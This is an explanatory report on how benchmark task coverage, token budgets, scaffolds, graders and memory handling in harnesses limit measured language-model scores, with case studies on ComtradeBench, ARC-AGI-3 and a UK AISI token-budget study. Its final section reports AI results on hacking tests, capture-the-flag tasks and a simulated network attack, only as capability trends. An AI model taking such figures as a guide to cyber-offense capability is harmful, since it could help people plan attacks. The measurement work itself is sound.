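# How task coverage and harness design limit the measured capability of language models

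## How a benchmark score is produced and what can cap it

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for grading the answers. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups run language models on benchmarks to learn what the models can do, and they usually report the percentage of tasks solved. That score depends on the model, the tasks in the benchmark, and the software that presents the tasks, carries out the model's actions and grades the results. If the benchmark has no hard tasks, or if the software stops long attempts before they finish, a strong model scores about the same as a weaker one.

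### From task to score

A claim about a model's capability nearly always covers more than the test behind it. "This model can do data analysis" covers an enormous number of possible jobs. The tasks a claim is meant to cover are its task space, and a benchmark samples perhaps a few hundred of them. The benchmark's coverage is the part of the task space that this sample reaches, by subject and by difficulty. Difficulty is easy to neglect, but NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a ten-member network of government bodies that test AI, warns that a benchmark that is too easy or too hard is no use for comparing models, however relevant its subject.

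*Harness-Bench* (2026) tests agents, which are language models that repeatedly take an action with a tool, such as opening a file or running code, see the result and choose the next action. One of its tasks, cleaning a set of sales data, illustrates how a score is produced. The evaluators place the input files in an isolated workspace and give the model a prompt, the text that states the job.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. The prompt, the model's earlier steps and the output of its tools must all fit inside it.

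An episode is one attempt at the task and begins with the first prompt. The scaffold is a program that calls the model, executes the action the model proposes, returns the result and calls the model again. Some actions change the data, while others, called probes, gather information, such as opening a file to see which columns it has. A question that an evaluator puts to a model is also called a probe. The episode ends when the model declares the job finished or uses up its budget, which is a fixed limit on tokens, actions, time or money.

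A token budget can run out long before the context window is full, because scaffolds commonly send the whole conversation so far to the model at every step. If an episode has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation ends at 100,000 tokens, but the model has read about 2.5 million in total. Whether that exceeds a budget of 1 million depends on what the evaluator counts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning.

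Last comes the grading. The scoring code of *Harness-Bench* looks only at the files and the state of the workspace that the agent leaves behind. It divides the task into modules with weights that add up to one, and a module earns its weight only if all its checks pass. The task score is

Q = g × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …),

where w is a module's weight, x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and g is a safety gate that drops to 0 if the agent has, say, disclosed sensitive data. In the sales example three modules pass and the reporting module, worth 0.21, fails, so the agent gets 0.79. Many benchmarks do without partial credit and record a plain pass or fail. The headline number is normally an average over all tasks.

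The harness is everything in this procedure except the model and the tasks: prompts, tools, memory handling, limits and scoring code. Usage varies, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an "evaluation harness", which runs the whole test and grades it, from an "agent harness", which is another name for the scaffold. The broad sense is more useful for tracing a low score, because any part of the harness can be the cause.

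Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, use a somewhat narrower sense that leaves the success criteria out, and they write the central step as a formula. At step t the harness builds a context

c_t = Context(g, o_<t, μ_t)

from the goal g (no relation to the safety gate above), the earlier observations o and a memory μ that the harness maintains. The model's output is then a draw from the distribution M(· | c_t). The model has no other view of the task. If the harness leaves an earlier observation out of c_t, the model can recover it only by spending another action on it, and only if the environment still allows that. The same paper keeps two outcomes apart that a pass rate merges: an agent may finish normally with a wrong result, or the episode may break off before the agent hands in anything usable. Both can end up in the average as a zero.

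### How much one setting can move a score

The simplest cap is a limit on answer length. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, changing only the maximum number of tokens per answer. The model scored 0.08 percent with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55 percent with 256, and 93.18 percent with 1,024. At 256 tokens, 59.2 percent of the answers hit the limit, although the score alone could be mistaken for that of a mediocre model. Raising the limit fourfold from 1,024 tokens brought no further gain.

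Scoring code can also lower a score after the model has finished. Verma took one model's saved answers and applied three plausible rules for finding the final number in each. The scores were 54.59, 87.87 and 90.37 percent. The worst rule sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

Some limits come from the company hosting the model rather than from the evaluator. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, called the same open models through different hosting companies. Three of the companies cut answers off below their advertised maximum length, even though the request had set a higher limit. Many other settings make little difference to the score. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness of sampling for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. The averages ranged from 74 to 80 percent, which is within the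 noise for such a small test.

### Four reasons for equal scores

All of this bears on what a reader can infer when two models get the same score. There are four possible explanations:

1. The models are equally able.
2. Both are near 100 percent, because the test is too easy to separate them.
3. Both are near zero, because it is too hard.
4. The setup blocks the tasks on which the models differ. It may stop the stronger model early, reject its correct answers, or do the difficult part of the work for both.

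Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when its top models score near the observed maximum and the scores no longer separate them. Ties near 100 percent or zero make evaluators suspicious because the scores are so extreme. But a blocked test's score ceiling, the highest score that any model could reach on that test under that harness, may lie anywhere. Models that all score about 50 percent may therefore have hit a ceiling, just like models that all score 99 percent, with no extreme score to alert evaluators.

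These explanations can also be mistaken for one another. Anthropic reports that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken, so a score of zero may reflect a fault in the test rather than a lack of ability. A tie near the top can mislead in the same way. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found such a case in a benchmark of their own.

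In ComtradeBench, an agent must collect trade records from a deliberately unreliable data service. It has to fetch every page, retry after errors, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the clean set. Two frontier models, Kimi and Claude, both scored 97.5 on the published leaderboard. A simple script with no language model scored 96.8, so the models' high scores do not show that they have mastered the task. The scaffold handled the retries, paging, cleaning and submission, which left the models little to do. The scoring code was also flawed because it checked the form of the submission and the agent's own description of it. It gave a set of invented records 0.987, the same score as the correct set.

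Zhang and colleagues write a score as S(m, c, j), the result of model m under scaffold c and scorer j. A leaderboard uses one scaffold and one scorer, and readers treat its scores as a property of m. In this case, S barely depended on m. The researchers then let the models make the decisions that the scaffold had been making, and graded the submitted records against the true ones. Eight models that had been indistinguishable under the old setup now scored from 0.000 to 0.974. Neither change alone would have separated the models. In a paired comparison using the old scaffold, the correct scorer gave all seven models the same score because it was grading the scaffold's work.

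The result comes from a preprint about one stylised benchmark. Under the repaired setup, a model also has to write out the entire cleaned record set itself, and the two weakest models may have scored zero because they failed at that task, not at the decisions the benchmark is about. The repair may therefore have removed one distortion but made the weak models' scores too low. The tie at the top, though, clearly had little to do with the models' ability.

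### An invented test with 100 tasks

Real cases tend to mix several causes, so a made-up example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose two models take a test of 100 tasks.

- Both models can solve the same 50 tasks, and need at most 100,000 tokens for each.
- Only the larger model can solve another 30, and each of these takes 500,000 tokens.
- The remaining 20 have faulty graders that reject every answer, right or wrong.

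With a budget of 200,000 tokens per task, both models score 50 percent. With 1 million, the smaller model still scores 50 percent and the larger one scores 80 percent. The larger model could already do the 30 long tasks, but the 200,000-token budget ended each attempt before it finished.

| Budget per task | Graders | Smaller model | Larger model | Score ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tokens | 20 faulty | 50% | 50% | 50% |
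| 1 million tokens | 20 faulty | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 million tokens | all repaired | 50–70% | 80–100% | 100% |

The ceilings assume that no model could do the long tasks in fewer than 500,000 tokens and that all 20 repaired tasks are solvable within 1 million. A model that could do some of the long tasks within 200,000 tokens could score above the 50 percent ceiling at that limit.

Suppose next that an evaluator suspects the token budget is limiting the scores and doubles it from 200,000 to 400,000. Both models still score 50 percent, but at 500,000 tokens their scores would differ by 30 points. A flat stretch in a curve of score against budget doesn't show that the models have reached their limit, because a budget larger than any tried could still raise their scores.

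Raising the token budget doesn't help with the faulty graders, which hide any difference between the models on those 20 tasks. Repairing the graders would add between 0 and 20 points to each model's score, so the gap at 1 million tokens could be anywhere from 10 to 50 points. The 30-point gap in the second row is correct for the test as it stood, but it is a poor estimate of the gap on a test with working graders.

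The sizes in this example are realistic. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. A researcher then found graders that marked "96.12" wrong because the reference answer was "96.124991…", ambiguous instructions, and some tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95 percent. Anthropic made these changes together and does not say how much each contributed.

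### What a score is for

Whether a ceiling counts as an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. An evaluator may want to compare models under common conditions, find the best performance one model can reach, or test a model together with the product software people use to access it.

Evaluators who want to compare models should use the same harness for all of them. For coding tests, Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent, and it warns that tailoring the harness to each model makes direct comparison difficult and encourages tuning to the test. However, a ranking produced with a shared harness holds only for that harness. In the invented example, the tie at 200,000 tokens accurately shows how the models compare at that limit, and a company that will never pay for more tokens can rely on it.

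Someone who needs to know whether a model can do a dangerous task at all needs to measure the upper end of its performance. This takes elicitation, the effort to get a model to show what it can do. Evaluators try different prompts, raise the reasoning effort or the budget, and read transcripts to see where attempts go wrong. NAAIMES accepts that prompts and settings may then differ between models, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its abilities, but insists that the scoring stay the same for all. It also warns that evaluators who tune prompts on the same tasks they report will overstate the model's abilities. Its guidance therefore has them tune on one portion of the tasks, typically 70 to 80 percent, and report results only on the rest.

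For the third purpose, the software is part of what is being tested. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, under a shared scaffold, and 55.4 percent under Claude Code, its maker's own coding product. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites both scores and observes that people read such numbers as facts about the model, about progress on the benchmark, or about the complete agent. It argues that only the last reading is well defined. That seems slightly too strong, since the paper also accepts that a fixed harness gives a valid ranking of models under that harness. But it fits the 55.4 percent score, which measures Opus 4.5 and Claude Code together.

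*BioAgent Bench* (2026), which tests agents on bioinformatics, presents its results as the combined performance of a model and its harness, not as a comparison of models alone. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), in which agents build climate models, also compares complete systems. It gives each run six hours and uses medium reasoning effort for subscription services and the provider's default for the rest. These conditions are sensible for a customer choosing between services, but if two systems tie under them, a longer run or a higher effort setting may still reveal differences between the underlying models.

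## ARC-AGI-3: what the harness lets a model remember

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games whose rules a player has to discover by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released it in March 2026 to test how well AI systems learn something new. The best language models scored below 1 percent at release. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under one harness and 99.9 percent under another. The two harnesses differed mainly in what they let the model remember from one move to the next.

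### The games and the scoring rule

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes each game as a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Each turn, the player sees the grid and chooses one action: one of five keys, an undo, or a click on a cell. No text explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. Nothing moves between turns, so speed doesn't matter. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced, so a player who has forgotten the early levels will struggle with the last ones. A player who loses can restart the level. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that this reset counts as an action and never reopens a completed level.

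Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, the semi-private set, and official scores come from this set. It keeps the last 55 for its competition.

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). It compares the number of actions a model needs with the number a person needed. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the upper-median player as the baseline, for example the third of five. If that player needed h actions and the model needed a, the model's score for the level is

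S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, because level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For a game with n levels of which the model completes the first k, the score is

E = min[ (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + k·S_k) / (1 + 2 + … + n) ]

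The benchmark score is the average of E over all games. The first term is a cap that keeps a model from making up for levels it didn't complete by playing the others very efficiently.

The paper's own examples use games with five levels, though real games have at least six. *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent on the benchmark, counts 183 levels in the 25 public games. If a model in a five-level game completes level 1 with twice the baseline's actions, matches the baseline on levels 2 and 3, and gets stuck on level 4, it earns (0.25 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 35 percent. Even with perfect play on the first three levels, it could not have scored more than 6/15, or 40 percent.

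The sources differ on the bonus for beating the baseline. The paper's text and *VISTA* (2026), which presents another agent for these games, give 115 percent as the maximum score for a level, but the paper's equation squares the 1.15, which allows 132 percent. The difference matters little because no game can score above 100 percent.

The harness also has an action budget. Because a full run can cost tens of thousands of dollars, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human baseline on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that late would earn at most 4 percent. That is right about the level itself, but the levels come in a fixed order, so the agent also loses every later level. An agent that needed six times the baseline on the first level of a five-level game and would play the rest at the human pace would score 93.5 percent without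 the cut-off and zero with it. How often this happens is unclear, but it is plausible, because frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### What the harness kept and what it dropped

ARC Prize wanted as little harness as possible for its official scores. It gave the model no tools and used a short prompt to tell it to win the game and reply with an action. It also told the model that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so anything the model wrote alongside its action could serve as notes.

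ARC Prize kept the harness this bare because of tests it ran before the release. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried these harnesses on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game. On another game it scored 0.0 percent with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games, so scores obtained with them are weak evidence of general intelligence. It also concluded that models could perceive the grids well enough, since one had scored almost perfectly on a game through the same interface. Neither conclusion rules out memory as the obstacle. The Duke harness let the model run code to search its own past moves, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper names context management as a central challenge of the benchmark.

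The first memory problem became known within three months. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported on 1 June that GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with only the action, so they had no notes from earlier turns. ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to state explicitly that context would carry forward, but it didn't retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore have played almost without notes when they scored 0.20 percent and 0.40 percent. Better notes alone would probably not have changed much at that stage, though, since Claude Opus 4.6, which belongs to neither family, scored only 0.50 percent.

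OpenAI found a larger problem in July, when it investigated the poor results of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. A reasoning model reasons at length in writing before it replies, and OpenAI usually keeps this text private. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded this text after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and its brief notes on them, but not the plans and insights behind those moves, so it had to make sense of the game again each time.

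The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation holds about 42 grids. The human baseline for one of the longer levels in the public set is about 50 actions, and Claude Opus 4.8 once took about 490 actions on a single level. In a game with levels this long, a model can no longer see the start of the level it is playing or the earlier levels where it learned the rules.

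OpenAI then changed two settings in its API, the interface through which other software calls its models. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The second, compaction, replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary so that the episode can continue. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent, where matching the baseline everywhere would earn 100 percent.

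The model also wrote about one-sixth as many output tokens as before. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the new harness just let it think for longer. It fits OpenAI's account that the model had been using most of its effort to work out the same game over and over.

The result calls for some caution because OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a better score. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two settings, so how much each contributed is unknown. It also set the context limit at 175,000 tokens, whereas the official harness measured the limit in characters. OpenAI says the two limits are nearly equivalent for these grids. A 25-point gain is too large to be explained by this difference.

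It is easy to mix up the scores from that month, because they come from different games as well as different harnesses:

| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 semi-private | ARC Prize's | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 public | ARC Prize's | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 public | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55 semi-private | ARC Prize's | 30.2% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2 percent, but the two scores come from different games and different harnesses. The public games are probably easier than the semi-private ones. The benchmark paper says that ARC Prize designed them to be easier, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on them under the official harness. However, the testing policy that ARC Prize had online in November 2026 says that the public set is harder.

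The episode also casts some doubt on how ARC Prize had interpreted earlier low scores. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces and attributed the failures to how the models think. GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43 percent, would mistake a game for Tetris, then Frogger, then Pong. It sometimes named the right rule and then failed to commit to it. A model that forgot its reasoning after each move might behave similarly. But the traces came from a separate "analysis mode" that asked the model to describe its thinking, so it's hard to say how much reasoning was lost in those runs. Only a rerun of GPT-5.5 with retained reasoning could tell the two explanations apart. Opus 4.7's typical mistake was to seize on a wrong theory and stick to it, which forgetting explains less well.

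### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it in two ways. The Standard harness is the minimal interface, the same for every company's models, in which a model carries forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's own company has built. For Astra these are the two from OpenAI's July experiment, retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran each harness on the semi-private games at all six reasoning settings, which control how much private working the model does before it replies:

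| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

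The headline scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent come from the best setting under each harness. When the setting is held fixed, the adapter adds 36 points at "max" and 80 at "low". Someone who tested Astra only at "low" under the Standard harness would have concluded that it can barely play.

Under the Standard harness, more reasoning generally raises the score, but the score at "none" is twice the score at "low". This may be because a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at "low" it does some of its reasoning in private, which the harness discards. That explanation is a guess, though it would fit what ARC Prize saw in June, when models that didn't reason in their visible replies carried nothing forward. ARC Prize also uses a single run per setting, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

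The "max" setting cost the least under both harnesses, probably because a model that thinks harder before each move needs fewer moves. Each extra move requires another call that sends the history again.

With the adapter, Astra's score rose from the middle of the scale to near the top. All six reasoning settings scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent, and their order no longer followed the amount of reasoning. The adapter removed the memory limit that had held Astra back, but it also made the games too easy to tell the settings apart. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra without any reasoning under the adapter beats Astra at maximum reasoning under the Standard harness by 34 points. That comparison is fair for this test, but it doesn't show that reasoning effort is unimportant once a model has a good memory, because scores this close to 100 percent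 show little about effort. The costs still suggest a difference between the settings, since "none" was the most expensive of the six adapter runs.

A model gets the full RHAE bonus for a level once it uses about 13 percent fewer actions than the human baseline. Under the adapter at "max", Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. A successor that needed half as many actions as Astra could therefore hardly score higher, though the raw action counts could still show the difference.

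ARC Prize also compared the harnesses on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved under both, including public games. On these, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used 49 percent fewer tokens. The comparison excludes games that Astra failed to solve under the Standard harness, so it doesn't cover the cases where the memory limit hurt most.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that Astra's score came from the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

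Even that comparison assumes that the Standard harness stayed the same between July and September. It probably did. The rewritten prompt dates from 1 June, before GPT-5.6 appeared on the leaderboard on 9 July, and both OpenAI in July and ARC Prize in September described a harness that keeps visible notes but not private reasoning. Some doubt remains because ARC Prize says that the notes stay with the model throughout the game, whereas a harness that drops everything beyond 175,000 characters would eventually drop old notes too.

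The spending allowance may also have changed. ARC Prize's policy limits a run to $10,000, and in June ARC Prize announced a hard limit on the cost of each game. Every Astra run in the table exceeded $10,000, the most expensive by a factor of five. If the limits applied to GPT-5.6 Sol in July, part of the gap between the two models comes from Astra's larger allowance.

### A common interface or each company's own

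ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which of these conditions a benchmark should use. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It believes an AGI wouldn't need outside help tailored to the task. The Standard harness supplies all the information a player needs to solve a game and lets the model decide what to write down, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed under these conditions. It also values a shared interface because it makes models from different companies comparable.

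OpenAI trains its models to reason in private before they reply or act, keeps that reasoning in the conversation, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, work the same way. OpenAI therefore argues that a harness without these features tests the models under conditions users never encounter, and it recommends that anyone comparing models rely on tests that keep the features on.

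The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Replying to OpenAI in July, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general API settings open to every user. The Decoder reports that he granted that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported. The adapter is legitimate by this standard. ARC Prize's original evidence against harnesses came from one that did very well on one game and failed another. That harness used strategies someone had worked out for particular games, and keeping a model's own reasoning doesn't give it such knowledge.

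The shared interface also favored some models over others. The original prompt, the same for every model, suited those that think aloud in their replies and put GPT and Gemini at a disadvantage. Models that do most of their thinking in private reasoning likewise lose the most when it is dropped. ARC Prize says it tries to test people and AI systems by the same procedure. Human testers remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, but they had no scratch pad like the model's visible notes.

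OpenAI's approach makes scores hard to compare, because memory systems differ from company to company. The evaluator also can't see the retained reasoning, and so can't check what the model carried from one move to the next.

So the harnesses measure different things, as ARC Prize now says in its testing policy. The Standard score indicates how well a model plays when it has to manage its memory through its own visible notes, under the same rules as its competitors, while the adapter score indicates how well it plays with the memory its maker designed for it. The choice between them depends on whether note-keeping is part of the ability in question. The adapter score is the better guide to whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game at all, because one successful run is enough to show that it can. The 62.7 percent then measures how much of that ability remains when the model has only its own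 notes.

Memory features don't guarantee a high score. In May 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation entered OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness with memory and the ability to run code, on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a separate list for custom setups. OpenClaw scored 5.2 percent on the public games.

ARC Prize has promised to publish both kinds of result from now on, clearly labelled. But in late November 2026 its summary table, *Results*, listed one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. It listed GPT-6 at 99.95 percent, which can only be the adapter score, and GPT-5.6 at 7.78 percent, its old score from the minimal harness. Readers could therefore easily make the same faulty comparison that TNW had corrected.

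Other companies' models have since reached the top too. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46 percent in October. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72 percent. These are probably adapter results, but the table doesn't show this. If they are, the rise from Opus 5's 30.16 percent in July to Fable 5.2's score reflects both a better model and better memory, and we can't separate the two effects from the table.

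With OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.37, six models now score within four points of each other. Changing only the reasoning setting moved Astra's score under the adapter by three points, so the order of these six means little. The benchmark still separates lower-scoring models well, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44 percent, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35.00 and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05. But without the harness labels, a reader can't tell how much of those gaps is due to memory.

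## Seven benchmarks run with larger token budgets

The ARC-AGI-3 harness limited what a model could remember. A more common limit is the number of tokens a model may use on a task. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a study in which models got far more tokens than usual on seven benchmarks. Some scores rose by more than ten points, while others hardly rose. On three of the benchmarks, newer models seemed to make better use of the extra tokens than older ones, so a tight budget can make progress between generations look smaller than it is.

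### How AISI ran the models

In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on the same five benchmarks. The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. AISI used 86 command-line tasks from TerminalBench and 12 public, expert-level mathematics problems from FrontierMath. It used 100 tasks from each of the other three benchmarks: software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, expert questions on many subjects from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and medical conversations from HealthBench, which grades replies against criteria written by doctors.

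AISI added results from two hacking tests it had run earlier. One has 71 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a single simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI ran ten models on the first test and five on the second, and only some of them are among the main six.

In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at every task, five under each of two conditions. All models used the same scaffold, a simple loop that compacted the conversation whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In the first condition, it got only the reply "Your answer has been saved", whether the answer was right or wrong. In the second, it learned whether the answer was correct, or on HealthBench how many points it had earned, and the attempt ended with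 the first fully correct answer. Otherwise, the scaffold prompted the model to refine its answer or try something different. To prevent endless loops, an attempt also ended when the model kept submitting the same answer, usually three times in a row.

### From a single score to a curve

For each attempt, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first handed in a correct answer. One long attempt then also shows what the result would have been at any smaller budget. Let s be the final score of an attempt, 1 if any answer was correct and 0 if none was, and let κ be the token count at which the model reached that score. The curve for the attempt is

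S(t) = s if t ≥ κ, and 0 otherwise,

and the curve for a benchmark is the average of S(t) over all attempts. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, s is the best score of any answer in the attempt.

To see whether a curve is still rising where the test stops, they calculate its slope at the cap, the largest budget they tried:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the score at a given budget. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.30, converts the gain from the last doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. Suppose a model makes 500 attempts with a cap of 10 million tokens. If 235 succeed by 5 million tokens and 250 by 10 million, the score rises from 47 to 50 percent. Then g is 3/0.30, or about 10, so a tenfold increase in tokens would add about 10 points if the score kept rising at the same rate.

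McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak when g is below 1, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. With 500 attempts, two late successes exceed that. On FrontierMath each model has only 60 attempts per condition, so a single late success adds 1.7 points and raises g to 5.5. Chance can therefore decide whether a FrontierMath curve counts as flat. A slope of zero also doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit, as the invented test with 100 tasks showed.

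### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table shows how much the six models' average score rose between the token budget that published evaluations typically use and the one AISI used. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
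| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on three of the five benchmarks barely changed, but TerminalBench, unlike the other two, gained little because AISI raised its token budget by only about a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, it gained more than HLE, and all six models were still improving at the cap.

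The usual budgets for the two software benchmarks are also generous estimates. Published TerminalBench evaluations limit time, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task, and SWE-Bench Pro evaluations limit the number of turns, from 50 to 250. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits into tokens and measured the gain from the upper end of each range. The lower ends are about 932,000 tokens for TerminalBench and 473,000 for SWE-Bench Pro. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of the work, instead reports a gain of about 25 percent on the two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. It doesn't specify whether that means percent or percentage points, but the gain is substantial either way.

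The FrontierMath result is uncertain, partly because it rests on only 12 problems. Each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points amounts to about one and a half problems. The gain also varied a lot, with a spread of 11.0 points, probably across the six models. McFadyen and colleagues add that newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training. That could inflate their scores, but it wouldn't easily explain why they needed more than a million tokens to solve a problem.

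### What newer models gain

A newer model can get a higher score in three ways, which McFadyen and colleagues measure separately:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts. Requiring two rules out most lucky successes.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve a task within its reach.
- Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within its reach.

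They estimated how each of these changes with a model's release date. The next table restates these estimates as the difference between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Output tokens per solved task | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | no clear change | +61 points |
| CTF tasks | +49 points | −75% | +22 points |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | −33% | +15 points |
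| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | no clear change | +22 points |
| HealthBench | +10 points | −49% | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | −19% | +10 points |

Reach grew on all six benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the CTF tasks and TerminalBench, it grew most on the hard tasks. Token savings were less consistent. They can also be misleading, because newer models solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only tasks that every model could solve, the savings remained on the four benchmarks that had originally shown them.

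All these figures come from the full budgets, so they alone don't show that a smaller budget would have hidden the differences. It would have done so only if newer models also gain more from each additional token. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's curve rises once it begins to solve tasks, then compared the order of the slopes with the order of release. A rank correlation of 1 would mean every newer model has a steeper curve than every older one. The correlation was 0.94 for the ten models on the CTF tasks and 0.60 for the six on FrontierMath and TerminalBench. On the other three benchmarks it was 0.2 or less.

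With six models, 0.60 means that 12 of the 15 pairs are in the expected order. A random order would put at least that many pairs in the expected order about 7 percent of the time, so this is only moderate evidence. The FrontierMath curves also support it. The curves for the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, flatten early, while those for later models generally keep rising. This difference is weaker without feedback.

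The hacking results are much stronger. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI estimated the longest hacking task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model can complete with an 80 percent success rate. For the best models, this length was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year's models was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. These estimates come from a fitted curve and one institute's private tasks, but the curve fitting is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

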